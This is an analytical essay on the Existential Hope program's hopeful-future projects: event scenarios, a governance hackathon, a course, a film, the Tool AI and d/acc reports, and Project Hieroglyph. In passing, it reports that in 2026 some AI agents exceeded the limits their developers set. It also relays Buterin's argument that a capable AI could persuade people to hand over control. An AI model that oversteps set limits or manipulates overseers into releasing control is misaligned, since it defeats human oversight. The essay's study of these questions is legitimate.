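*Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, which the program posted on LessWrong in September 2025, argued that people lack familiar ways to talk about good futures. It said that people discussing the future turn to *Black Mirror*, *Brave New World* and *1984*. Those discussing AI also have "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, and the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a powerful machine built to make paperclips converts everything into them. The prize was for metaphors and short explanations that could give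 people similar shorthand for abundant clean energy or the end of infectious disease.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, is the program's closest partner and also thinks positive visions are in short supply. In *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, the institute cites the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s, particularly *Star Trek*, as proof that stories can spark invention. It concedes that technology has yet to solve the most pressing problems as promised, and concludes that new hopeful stories are needed even more. But if a generation grew up on *Star Trek* and the problems remained, perhaps something other than a lack of stories was holding people back.

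The program's case depends mostly on the idea that seeing a picture of a good future will influence what people choose to work on. *What if the future could actually be good?*, the introduction to the Existential Hope newsletter, says that what readers choose to study or work on has a real effect on where the world goes. Duettmann made a stronger claim in her Quartz essay, that optimistic visions motivate people to act more than vivid dystopian ones do, but she offered no evidence for it there.

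Even if she is right, the argument also depends on inspired people choosing work that helps, an assumption the program rarely states. A student who sees a film about AI curing diseases might go into AI safety, or might join a company racing to build the most powerful system first, and could sincerely describe either choice as a commitment to a brighter future. The LessWrong commenter who worried in 2015 about rival groups chasing private eucatastrophes had this problem in mind.

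The program sometimes states its case more strongly than it needs to. "We cannot create what we cannot imagine," according to the Foresight Institute's page of workshop reports. This is the literal form of the steering claim, and the history of the industrial revolution counts against it. The announcement of the film has a milder version, that people who can't picture a good future can't build toward it. The chain requires only that a good picture makes people somewhat more likely to do useful work.

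### Six futures from one day

On 27 February 2023 the institute held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco, as a satellite of an effective altruism conference. Toby Ord, who had helped to coin the term "existential hope" in 2015, gave a fireside chat, and the economist Robin Hanson spoke about the far future. The participants also produced six scenarios, none much longer than 200 words. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) prints them in full, and Erkers later read them aloud on the Foresight Institute's podcast episode *Existential Hope Special* (2023).

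| Scenario | What it pictures | Difficulty it names |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Revolution | AI helps people learn much faster and settle conflicts | Protecting privacy; keeping control of AI out of a few hands |
| Multigenerational Habitat in Space | Communities on Earth and in space share cheap energy | None |
| AI-Enabled Personal Flourishing | AI coaches help people act on their deeper values | Keeping AI in line with society's values |
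| Good Singularity | A basic income, fewer wars and well-paced technological growth | None |
| Flying Cows | Unlimited clean energy, and e-bikes that fly over the countryside | Climate change; corporate control of AI |
| Human-AI Partnership | AI mediates between communities, and everyone benefits | None |

*Good Singularity* is the best one to examine because it is the only one with dates. In it, technology grows in balance with human flourishing and the existential risks are small. Everyone receives a basic income, and a "true truth system" makes every part of society transparent and accountable. Within ten years there are fewer wars, higher approval ratings for Congress and "windfall trusts", presumably funds that would share out exceptional profits from AI. Activist groups start up faster and the economy thrives. After fifty years the full scenario has come true.

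The ten-year signs have the merit that a reader in 2033 could check some of them, but they are weak signs. Gallup's highest approval rating for Congress, 84 percent, came in October 2001, a month after terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people, so a high rating can mean that a country is frightened.

The scenario doesn't explain how its institutions would work. It gives no amount for the basic income. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly 70 percent of federal revenue in 2023. The windfall trusts might be meant to fund the basic income, but the scenario doesn't connect the two. It also doesn't explain who would run the truth system or what would happen to people who disagreed with its findings. China's famine after 1958 shows how much damage an official truth can do when nobody dares to contradict it.

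The most serious gap concerns AI itself. The scenario assumes that technology advances at an "optimum rate" and always in line with human values. People who fear advanced AI doubt that anyone can arrange either. Someone would have to decide what rate is best and make every company and government keep to it, and researchers would have to find a way to give machines human values and check that they had succeeded.

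Other scenarios have similar gaps. *Human-AI Partnership* describes a "Pareto-optimal utopia" where everyone benefits, but economists call a situation Pareto-optimal when no change could help one person without hurting another, which can be true even if one person owns everything. *Flying Cows* does describe climate change and the concentration of AI in corporations as huge obstacles, but it doesn't explain how people overcome them. It would be unfair to expect much more from groups that had part of one day. But one of the program's purposes for such scenarios is to map the developments and challenges on the way, and the six do little of that.

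### Designing institutions

At its next large event, the institute asked participants to describe good futures and also how to reach them. The event was a hackathon, a short and intensive design contest, held with the Future of Life Institute on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. It brought together 61 people, including mentors and judges. Erkers (2024), in *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*, describes the task as designing institutions that could guide "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

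Participants first drew up 36 goals and voted on which group of goals was most pressing. Each had three votes. Of the 142 votes, global governance and cooperation received 40 and the safe development of AI received 31. Picturing and planning for futures, the program's own field, tied for last place with 14. Teams then sketched institutions, had others criticize them, and built prototypes such as a draft policy or a survey. Six judges scored the results from 1 to 100 on expected impact, feasibility and the quality of the prototype.

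The nine proposals varied widely in ambition. One team wanted governments to agree in advance to attend a world convention on AI once the technology passed certain milestones, and it planned next to define those milestones and circulate the proposal. Another proposed an institute to certify the organisations that test AI systems for safety. Far more ambitiously, a team developing an open-source operating system for brain-computer interfaces listed among its goals raising everyone's baseline happiness a thousandfold. A one-person team proposed software for managing the Earth.

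The judges gave first place and $10,000 to the Flourishing Foundation, which planned to develop measures of well-being and a public certificate for AI products that support it. Two teams shared second place and received $5,000 each. One, the Global Deliberation Coordinator, wanted to convene representative groups of people from around the world to advise on decisions about AI and other global problems. The other proposed to publish scenarios of the AI futures that companies, large states and armed forces overlook.

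This was a clear advance on the 2023 scenarios because every team had to say what it would do next, and the convention proposal named a first step that a small group could take. In *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* (May 2024), Duettmann and Erkers wrote that all three winners were being incubated into real institutions. By then the scenario project appeared as the Transformative Simulations Research Institute, and its emphasis had moved from informing the public to running wargames and role-playing exercises to help policymakers avoid disaster.

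The hackathon may deserve only part of the credit for whatever the three achieved, because they might well have started something similar without it. One member of the winning team had already co-founded a group called the Conscious Tech Collective, and the winners appear in a photo caption in the hackathon report as "the Conscious Collective". Another was already a Foresight fellow.

### Fellows, guests and students

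The Foresight Fellowship supports early-career scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs for a year, and the institute reserves seven places each year for Existential Hope fellows. One of them, Fin Moorhouse, had been on the world convention team at the hackathon and wrote the essay series *Better Futures* with the philosopher Will MacAskill. More than any other part of the program, the fellowship supports people's work directly instead of relying on a picture of the future to inspire it.

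In the podcast, Duettmann and Erkers interview scientists, founders and philosophers about the futures they want and how their work contributes. It got its own feed in June 2025, starting with the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins. Later guests included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrolled AI, and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. In June 2026 Peter Diamandis, whose XPRIZE Foundation runs a competition for hopeful films, gave an argument that Polak could not have made. Existential Hope's newsletter titled his episode "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way". If AI models trained on human writing pick up the behaviour of fictional villains, hopeful stories might do some good without changing anyone's mind. Researchers can test this claim about AI training separately from any claim about human motivation.

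The free course also grew out of the hackathon. It teaches worldbuilding, the detailed design of an imagined society, and backcasting, the backward reasoning that Boulding used. The institute made the course with the Future of Life Institute, which gives its date as February 2025, and offers it on the teaching site Udemy. According to the *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, students watch a module, complete a short activity that adds one layer to a world set in 2035, and can submit the finished world to a public gallery. In May 2026 the program opened a $10,000 contest for such worlds, and its criteria included a path from the present that a reader could follow.

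The course also covers the dangers of AI. Its guest lecturers include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute on existential risk and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, on the companies that build the most advanced AI. Announcing the course on the Effective Altruism Forum, the user elte acknowledged that it would probably offer no new concepts to readers who already worried about AI. It was meant for newcomers, particularly those without technical training, and seems well suited to them as an introduction.

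In the ten weeks from mid-April 2026, the program's newsletter carried five podcast interviews and five essays written with outside contributors, three of them on fertility, ageing and chronic disease. On 13 April it published an analysis of more than 100 conversations and essays on positive futures, intended to identify the best technology that doesn't exist yet. A collection that size can show which hopes recur among people who already think and write about good futures. Other people, such as taxi drivers or nurses, might name different technologies, and counting mentions wouldn't show which technology would do the most good.

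The same few people also recur across the program. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, spoke at the 2023 day, judged the hackathon, and lectures in the course. Aguirre also judged the hackathon and lectures in the course. At least two other speakers from 2023 returned as hackathon participants, and a third as a mentor. Small networks are normal for small organisations and can get things done quickly, but they are a poor sample of the people who will live in the future under discussion.

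### A day in 2035

The program's most concrete picture of a good future is a 2026 animated short film that follows an AI auditor through an ordinary day in 2035, after AI has gone well. The program made it with Elizabeth Cox, a former producer at the educational video maker TED-Ed, and based it on a scenario with contributors from Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities. According to the announcement, the makers were thinking about what it would be like if breakthroughs that normally take decades arrived in years, how AI could make government more inclusive, and what people would do with the time it freed. At the end of the announcement, the program asks viewers what is missing.

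One viewer of Existential Hope said its world did not look good, because it looked lonely. The auditor in the film seems to live alone, works alone, commutes with nobody else in sight, and meets her friends virtually. The film shows a group of children, but each is at a separate screen. The auditor has a conversation in a natural setting and will see a friend the next day, but the viewer said this "feels like decoration mostly". The viewer suggested that in an ideal future, children would spend most of their time together, outdoors or at least moving about. The auditor would work with colleagues, who would ask better questions about the AI's findings than she could by reading them alone.

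This is one comment, and nobody knows how many viewers felt the same. An empty train is also cheaper to animate, so the passenger may be alone more because of the budget than because of anyone's ideal. But the makers had to decide whether the train would be empty or full, even if they never thought about it. Almost everyone accepts the word "flourishing", but once a film shows a flourishing person's home, job and journey to work, viewers can see that they wanted different things.

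The picture depends on whose day is described. An auditor has paid, skilled work that exists because AI does so much else. The same world would look different to someone whose job AI had taken, or to a farmer with no interest in auditing. Contributors from AI companies might also find it natural to imagine a world where their products have succeeded and people check the results. Students in Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* have pictured other arrangements. In *The Open Horizon Network*, one of the worlds in the course's gallery, society has turned away from profit-driven digital monopolies. In *The Dawn of the Living Council*, corporate technology networks have collapsed and open-source AI has replaced them. The program counts both as hopeful futures, and Anthropic and DeepMind in their present form would have no place in either.

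The gallery offers many pictures of the future, which is a reasonable response to this disagreement. But the film had a professional producer and researched sources, while the students' worlds are on a web page that few people are likely to browse. Whoever chooses which picture to animate therefore has a large influence on which future people come to think of as the good one.

### Money from the Future of Life Institute

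In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) listed a recommended grant of $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope program. The grant's stated aims are "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide technology, and more participation and perspectives from around the world. The second aim addresses the program's narrow circle of participants, and progress on it would be easy to measure.

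The funder campaigns on AI but doesn't sell it. In 2023 it organised the open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Two of its staff were among the hackathon's six judges. It also lists the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways reports among its projects, and one of them describes a future of powerful but controllable AI tools. A future in which people keep AI firmly under control fits the funder's campaign. That doesn't make the picture wrong, and the Foresight Institute might have held the same view without the grant.

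In 2024, the Future of Life Institute also ran *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest for creative work about the risks of AI far more capable than people. According to the institute's podcast, the grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd in which television writers work out how a superintelligent AI would behave as the villain of their show. Funding both hopeful and frightening stories is consistent if fear helps motivate safeguards and hope helps people plan for windfalls. It would be more informative to find out which kind of story influenced which people.

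### What the program has changed

The program has produced a lot for its size: six scenarios, nine institutional designs, a course, a film, a podcast, several prize contests and a yearly group of fellows. Its newsletter had over 17,000 subscribers in May 2026. The program's reports and announcements do not measure what anyone did differently afterwards, and its public pages mention no evaluation of its effects.

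The three institutions in incubation in 2024 are the closest thing the program has to an outcome. Judging the hackathon's effect would require knowing what they went on to do and whether their founders would have done it anyway. The fellowship's effect is also hard to judge, because the institute chooses people who are already ambitious and interested in good futures. With seven fellows a year, even a careful comparison with rejected applicants would take many years to detect an effect unless it was very large.

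The course offers a much better opportunity for a test. The program could use a lottery to give half of the next thousand people who sign up immediate access and have the rest wait six months. It could then ask everyone what they had applied for, studied, joined or given money to in the meantime. A difference between the groups would be the first direct evidence for the last link of the chain. The institutes could test *Writing Doom* and the film about the auditor in the same way, by showing them to different groups. Either study would cost little compared with $485,000.

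## AI Pathways, two scenarios for 2035

In August 2025 the Existential Hope program published AI Pathways, a pair of reports by Linda Petrini and the program's director, Beatrice Erkers. Each report describes one path AI could take up to 2035. In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that people use as tools and that have little freedom to act on their own. In the d/acc scenario, people speed up the development of protective technologies and try to keep control of them from concentrating in a few hands.

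Petrini and Erkers worked for months, interviewing specialists and then taking their drafts through several rounds of comments, whereas the groups that produced the program's 2023 scenarios had part of one day. In its launch post, the Foresight Institute thanks thirteen contributors for each report. The Tool AI list includes the economist Anton Korinek, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, researchers at Google and Anthropic, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped coin "existential hope". The d/acc list includes Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term, the economist Glen Weyl, the vaccine developer Soham Sankaran, and two of the institute's own leaders, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson.

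The institute warns readers not to treat the reports as the position of any listed contributor. Someone who found a scenario far-fetched would be listed in the same way as its keenest supporter. Nobody is on both lists, and each includes a leading advocate of its idea, with Buterin on the d/acc list and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, on the Tool AI list. Advocates are a good source for learning what an idea means, but critics are more likely to find its flaws.

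Petrini and Erkers chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in detail. The institute says most discussion concerns a few other trajectories, which involve artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task), its arrival within a few years, or control by a few powerful bodies. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that April, had two endings. In one, AI kills everybody, and in the other, a small committee controls superintelligence. Readers who disliked both endings had good reason to want other scenarios.

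The Foresight Institute describes each scenario as plausible "given specific conditions". In a notice on LessWrong, it says that the scenarios are starting points for criticism, not predictions or endorsements. A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its conditions is plausible. If a future depends on five independent conditions, and each has an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five is about 33 percent. It is therefore useful to ask which condition is least likely to be met.

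### Life with tools

Petrini and Erkers use "Tool AI" to mean powerful, controllable systems with limited agency (the ability to pursue goals without a person directing them). They explore whether such systems could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI without the risks of building it.

Aguirre had argued for this future in an essay that he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025). He thinks that unchecked development of systems that are smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose will almost inevitably lead to machines replacing people. He worries about systems that combine all three properties, but a system can be extremely capable without having them all. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold far outperforms people at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does only that task and takes no actions. It has predicted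 the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

For example, a patient in 2035 might have a shadow on a lung scan. The hospital's software would compare the scan with millions of others, list the likely causes and point to the evidence for each. The doctor would decide whether to operate, explain the decision to the patient, and be accountable if it was wrong. In the same city, a council might use a model to estimate how ten possible bus networks would affect journey times, then debate them and vote. In both cases AI would supply much of the knowledge, but the same people would make the decisions as before.

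The main difficulty is that autonomy comes in degrees. Few people would call a programming assistant an agent if it only suggests the next line of code. But it might also write a whole function when asked, run the tests and correct the function until they pass, or fix a list of bugs overnight. Somewhere in this progression the tool becomes an agent, and no step looks like the obvious place to stop.

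Requiring a person to approve every action does not guarantee human control either. If a job takes 300 steps and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approvals alone take 100 minutes. A busy employee will soon approve steps without reading them, and the system, though nominally a tool, will act as an agent. In *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the project, Erkers discussed the trade-off between safety and speed, which this delay illustrates. Human control is worth having only if the person has time to think, but a competitor can work faster by cutting that time.

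### Whether anyone would stop at tools

The Tool AI scenario assumes that developers will choose to sell systems with limited autonomy and that buyers will want them. The economic argument against this is that buyers may prefer systems that do the whole task. A map application tells a driver where to turn, but many people would pay for a car that drove itself if it were safe and cheap. Agents have the same appeal in an office, because they spare the customer both the work and the effort of learning how to do it.

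*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, models two extremes. In one scenario, AI consists only of assistive tools that make human workers more productive. In the other, agents perform tasks at least as well as people do and can copy themselves. The key difference is that copying lets a firm expand without hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and a tool that doubles what each can do. To produce the work of 1,000 people without the tool, it must hire and train another 400. A firm with agents can instead add to its workforce by running more copies, for as long as it can pay for computing. Current systems lie between these extremes because people still have to check much of what agents produce, but every improvement in reliability moves them towards the second.

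Events since the reports appeared have mostly gone against the assumption. During 2026 businesses adopted agents quickly, particularly for writing software, and the leading developers competed to build agents that could work longer without help. Some agents exceeded the limits their developers had set. The heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development that year, but this is different from favouring Tool AI, because a company could use the extra time to test a more autonomous agent and then release it. Their companies went on selling agents.

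People may support limits as citizens that they ignore as customers. Shoppers in the 1840s kept buying cheap cotton despite the child labor in the mills, and Parliament limited working hours there anyway. Aguirre answers the economic argument in a similar way. In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May 2026, he argued that companies are caught in races for attention, emotional attachment, automation and superintelligence. He wants purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, and he doesn't expect the market to produce them on its own. His proposed measures include legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system and cooperation between countries.

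An example with invented figures shows how liability could work. Two rival firms each earn 6 if both sell only tools. If both sell agents, a price war and the cost of accidents leave each with 4. If only one sells agents, it earns 8 and its rival earns 2. Each firm earns more by selling agents whatever the other does, so both sell agents and earn 4 instead of 6. Suppose a law then makes any firm that sells agents pay for the harm those agents cause, at an average cost of 3. Against a rival selling tools, a firm would now earn 5 from agents and 6 from tools. Against a rival selling agents, it would earn 1 from agents and 2 from tools. Both firms therefore sell tools and earn 6.

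Courts have begun to assign this kind of responsibility in small cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The sum was under 1,000 Canadian dollars, and a penalty that small would not change what any company builds. Liability discourages autonomy only if the penalties are comparable to the profits, and it fails if a developer can move to a country without such a law. This is why Aguirre's list includes international cooperation.

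The Tool AI scenario is therefore a weak forecast of what companies will do if nobody intervenes, but a much stronger description of what a set of laws might achieve. The Foresight Institute asked Aguirre to test the scenario in the Existential Hope Podcast's *Tools or Agents?* (2025), an episode on the incentives, liability rules and design choices that could bring it about. He knows the arguments well, but he is among the best-known supporters of Tool AI, and an executive who sells agents would have tested the scenario harder.

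### What Buterin means by d/acc

Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, makes a more basic objection to Tool AI, and his own proposal, d/acc, grew partly out of it. He set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that, according to Fortune (2023), answered the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress.

Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has brought enormous benefits and that delay does harm. Unlike Andreessen, he thinks technology needs steering, because some kinds make the world better much more reliably than others and the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to them. He argues that solar panels, for example, became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them, and companies and governments to pay for the research. This resembles the modest reading of Polak, in which a shared aim coordinates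 people, though concern about the climate was as much a fear as a hope.

Buterin also asked people to name any depiction of a world with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, and the answers disappointed him. By far the most common was the Culture, the interstellar civilization in Iain Banks's novels, where people live in comfort for about 400 years alongside AIs called Minds. Buterin objects that the Minds run everything and the humans are effectively their pets. *Star Trek*, which the Future of Life Institute holds up as a model of hopeful fiction, keeps humans in command, but he doubts that this could last, because a human captain would be slower and less well informed than the ship's computer, and civilizations that handed over control would outcompete those that refused. He compares the computer to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and thinks that,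 given enough time to talk, the adult would persuade the child to sign a release.

For the same reason, Buterin doubts that people with tools could remain in charge. He writes that someone will eventually build a superintelligent AI unless a world government is powerful enough to detect every small group trying to do so, and that no combination of people "using tools with their hands" could hold its own against such an AI. When the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Aguirre whether anyone could make a safe superintelligent AI, he said he hoped so but feared maybe not. He concludes that people should not build it.

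Much of this disagreement depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. If it takes a building full of specialised chips that uses as much electricity as a city, inspectors could find it, as nuclear inspectors look for enrichment plants. Kristian Rönn, one of the contributors to the Tool AI report, runs a company that works on verifying where AI chips are. But if better methods let a few computers do the same work, limits on autonomy would restrict only people who chose to follow them. The most advanced systems still need the large buildings, but the computing required for a given level of performance has been falling every year.

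In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin spells out the name as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, an idea he credits to effective altruists, who call it differential technology development. He begins with the balance between attack and defence. When defence is easy, he argues, people are safer and can have freer governments. Switzerland has been able to leave most decisions to its cantons and voters partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He finds the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. He wants technology to make defence easier for everyone.

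| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Examples from the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large scale | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without distant suppliers |
| Physical, microscopic | Natural and engineered pandemics | Air filters, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hackers and others whom everyone agrees are attackers | Secure chips in phones, proofs that protect privacy |
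| Information | Falsehoods and scams, where people may disagree about who is attacking | Fact-checking notes, prediction markets |

An experiment on Gitcoin, a platform for funding public software, helps to explain Buterin's preference for defence over punishment. Gitcoin uses quadratic funding, a method that Buterin developed with Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig. The formula takes the square root of each donation to a project, adds the roots and squares the total. It favours projects that many people value, so a hundred people who give $1 each earn their project $10,000, while one person who gives $100 earns only $100. A matching fund makes up the difference as far as its money allows. After some influencers on Twitter collected large sums, Buterin proposed also letting people pay $1 to reduce what a project received. Many users hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much easier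 to agree on what to support than on whom to punish, and that technologies that make punishment unnecessary are therefore valuable. For example, an air filter in a school removes a virus without anyone having to decide who brought it in.

### Life with shared defences

The launch post acknowledges that d/acc has often remained abstract, partly because it is deliberately plural, so Petrini and Erkers set out to make it concrete. In their scenario, technologies for coordination drive progress in science, government and infrastructure, and much of the initiative is bottom-up. The contributors they list cover a similar range of fields, from vaccines and open-source hardware to privacy and public goods funding.

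Buterin's essay suggests what a resident might notice. To vote in an online consultation, she uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. It confirms that she is a citizen and has not already voted, without revealing which citizen she is. When she reads a misleading post, she also sees a correcting note, which software selected because people who usually disagree with one another found it helpful. Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, already works this way. Her city consults residents with software such as pol.is, which lets people vote on short statements and identifies those that opposing groups agree on. Buterin concedes that he is stretching "defence" to cover tools like these, which help well-meaning people agree instead of protecting them from anyone.

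He also concedes that no one can sort every technology into attack and defence. For example, a company can use software that finds security flaws to repair its systems, but a thief can use the same software to break in. Whether such software favours defence depends on who uses it first and how quickly companies can install the repairs. The term d/acc does not settle such cases, so anyone who wants to fund defensive technology will have to judge them repeatedly.

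Buterin writes that one version of a civilization's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided people make the effort, as they did with smog and the ozone layer. In both cases people lived with the problem for years before they solved it. A superintelligent AI that set out to harm people might not give them that time. Buterin himself says that such an AI might leave no survivors, so these past successes offer little reassurance about the danger he takes most seriously.

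Buterin fears that AI will remove the practical limits on tyranny, because a government with cheap surveillance and robot soldiers no longer needs the cooperation of many people. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed for ten years or controlled by a single body with a ten-year lead. The polls varied the platform and the kind of monopolist, and delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample, but he suggested that an outright ban on the most advanced AI research, with exceptions for medicine, might be more popular than a licensing system that leaves it to a few companies.

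He doubts that a balance of power would last if many groups had their own powerful AI, the obvious alternative to a monopoly. Ethereum's developers worked hard to keep any one program from running most of their network, and the largest program's share fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. If that was difficult for a community devoted to decentralization, keeping rival superintelligences evenly matched would probably be harder, since they could improve themselves. He proposes that people gradually merge with the machines, first through tools that work closely with human thought, then through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually by copying minds onto computers. He admits that the later stages "get weird". Many people who like the idea of air filters and better voting software would not want any of this.

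Erkers has discussed combining the two pathways, which are partly compatible. Tools that leave decisions to people would suit a society that wants power spread widely. But keeping every developer to AI with limited autonomy requires an authority that can inspect and punish, and d/acc exists because of suspicion of such authority. Buterin reduces the conflict by being willing to consider a ban and accepting government intervention if changing the culture fails, but how much enforcement a free society can tolerate is still an open question.

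The essay won over readers from opposing camps. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised it for bringing together ideas that people often think are in tension. Buterin thought the message "you should just stop" gave AI developers nothing to do, whereas the message of d/acc is to build, and to be selective about what you build. This is an advantage over most pictures of the future, because a programmer can start work on a defensive technology immediately. It also suits Buterin, whose own field, blockchains and cryptography, is among the things he wants to accelerate. But he has also backed air filters and vaccines, which are outside his field, through Balvi, an organisation funded by an accidental windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

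### A vaccine in a month, worked backwards

Boulding's workshops used backcasting, a term the Canadian energy researcher John Robinson coined in 1982. The planner works backward from the goal until reaching a step that someone can take this year.

The d/acc pathway has a goal that suits the method. Buterin describes a world where monitoring systems automatically detect a new pandemic and, within a month, people everywhere can get an open-source vaccine that is made locally and taken as a nasal spray or inhaled mist. He sets no date, so the scenarios' end point, 2035, can serve as one.

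A thirty-day schedule leaves no time for a clinical trial if it takes five days to notice the virus, two to design the vaccine, fourteen to make it and nine to deliver it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose nine weeks later. The United States did not authorise any Covid vaccine until December, and trials and manufacturing took up most of that time. To meet a thirty-day schedule, nearly all the testing would have to happen before the pandemic starts.

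| Date | What must be true | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Sensors detect a new virus within days, nearby factories make the vaccine, and people take it at home | Health services, manufacturers |
| 2030 | A nasal vaccine has succeeded in a large trial, and regulators allow makers to swap in a new virus's genetic code without repeating that trial | Drug regulators, health ministries |
| Now | Large trials of nasal vaccines begin, regulators draft the rules for substitution, and cities test sewage and air for viruses | Research funders, vaccine companies, regulators, city governments |

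Some of this has precedents. Regulators let manufacturers change the strains in the flu vaccine every year without proving its effectiveness again, and in 2022 China and India each approved a Covid vaccine that people inhale or take through the nose. But in August 2025, the month AI Pathways launched, the US health department cancelled almost $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, which are among the quickest to redesign.

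Working backwards shows that the most urgent step is up to drug regulators, who are central authorities, even though the finished system would be decentralized. It also shows that any help from AI in detecting the virus and designing the vaccine would save days at most, while the regulators' rules could save months. A picture of 2035 alone would not have made that clear. The exercise cannot show how likely the regulators are to act.

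### Questions for forecasters

To involve people with no stake in the scenarios, the institute worked with Metaculus, a website where the public estimates the probability of future events and builds up a record of accuracy. The forecasting questions cover milestones in each pathway, and each question needs a rule for deciding the answer. Most of the goals in the 2023 scenarios had no such rule, so AI Pathways comes closer than the program's other work to a vision that events could prove wrong.

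The questions came with a $5,000 prize for the eight contributors who wrote the best comments. The contest ended in November 2025, and the questions stay open until 2030. Rewarding comments was sensible because judging the estimates would have taken years, and a good comment can identify a missing condition. But the prize therefore rewarded argument rather than accuracy, which will count only when the questions resolve. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the result, where lower is better. An 80 percent estimate scores 0.04 if the milestone happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

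The scores will measure how well people predicted the milestones, but not whether the pathways were worth following. Judging that would require conditional questions. For example, forecasters might give a cure for some disease a 30 percent chance by 2035 if governments restrict autonomous agents, and 32 percent if they do not. By that estimate, the restriction would barely lower the chance of a cure, as supporters of Tool AI hope. If the second figure were 60 percent, those supporters would have to explain why the added safety was worth halving the chance of a cure. Questions that close in 2030 also cover only the first half of the period, and the disagreement about tools and agents may not be settled by then.

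Several of the people involved have more than one role. Aguirre contributed to the Tool AI report, co-founded Metaculus and runs the institute that recommended the program's latest grant. Deger Turan of Metaculus contributed to the d/acc report. These overlaps matter less for forecasts than for most judgments, because anyone can submit an estimate and the estimates can be checked against what happens. They would matter if the same people chose which milestones to ask about.

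One small piece of evidence suggests that the reports had limited reach. In July 2026, eleven months after AI Pathways launched, *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely followed in AI circles, said that nobody had a plan for advanced AI and that people couldn't even visualize what success would look like. Its author may have missed AI Pathways, or may have read both reports and still thought that nobody had explained how the world gets safely through the arrival of advanced AI.

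## Project Hieroglyph and fiction written to inspire engineers

Project Hieroglyph began at Arizona State University more than a decade before AI Pathways and presented its futures in short stories for engineers, where AI Pathways used reports. The novelist Neal Stephenson founded it to supply hopeful pictures of things people could build, such as a steel tower tall enough to launch spacecraft from. Advanced AI was never its main subject, but the project had an unusually definite theory of how an imagined future changes what people make. Anyone who hopes a film or scenario about AI will influence its builders is relying on something like that theory.

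### A picture that many engineers share

Early in 2011 Stephenson told a conference called Future Tense how much he regretted the decline of American space flight. In *Innovation Starvation* (2011), the essay that followed, he recalls watching the early Gemini missions as a small boy and the last space shuttle launch at 51. He took the decline as a sign that society could no longer get big things done. His other example was energy, because the United States still depended on oil almost forty years after the oil shock of 1973.

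His audience was more confident than he was that science fiction could help. Some thought it draws people into science and engineering, which Stephenson considered true and somewhat obvious. Others proposed what he called the Hieroglyph Theory, that a good science fiction story shows a complete, plausible world in which some invention already exists, with an internal logic that satisfies an engineer. The invention then becomes an icon that everyone in the field recognises and understands in the same way. Stephenson's examples are Isaac Asimov's robots, Robert Heinlein's rocket ships and William Gibson's cyberspace.

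Such an icon would be useful because each engineer in a large organisation works on a thin slice of the problem. In a laboratory of 500 engineers, 124,750 pairs of people might need to agree about something. If they can all compare their decisions with one picture that everybody knows, only 500 comparisons are needed. Stephenson likens management by command to running a modern economy out of a Politburo, and the shared goal to a market in which people coordinate themselves.

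But a Heinlein novel about a rocket leaves out details such as the diameter of a fuel line. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, and NASA coordinated their work with written specifications, schedules and an elaborate procedure for approving changes. Stephenson wants more achievements like Apollo, but Apollo depended on the kind of management he dislikes. The image of a Moon rocket probably helped people choose the work and put up with its hours, but Stephenson had already called that effect obvious.

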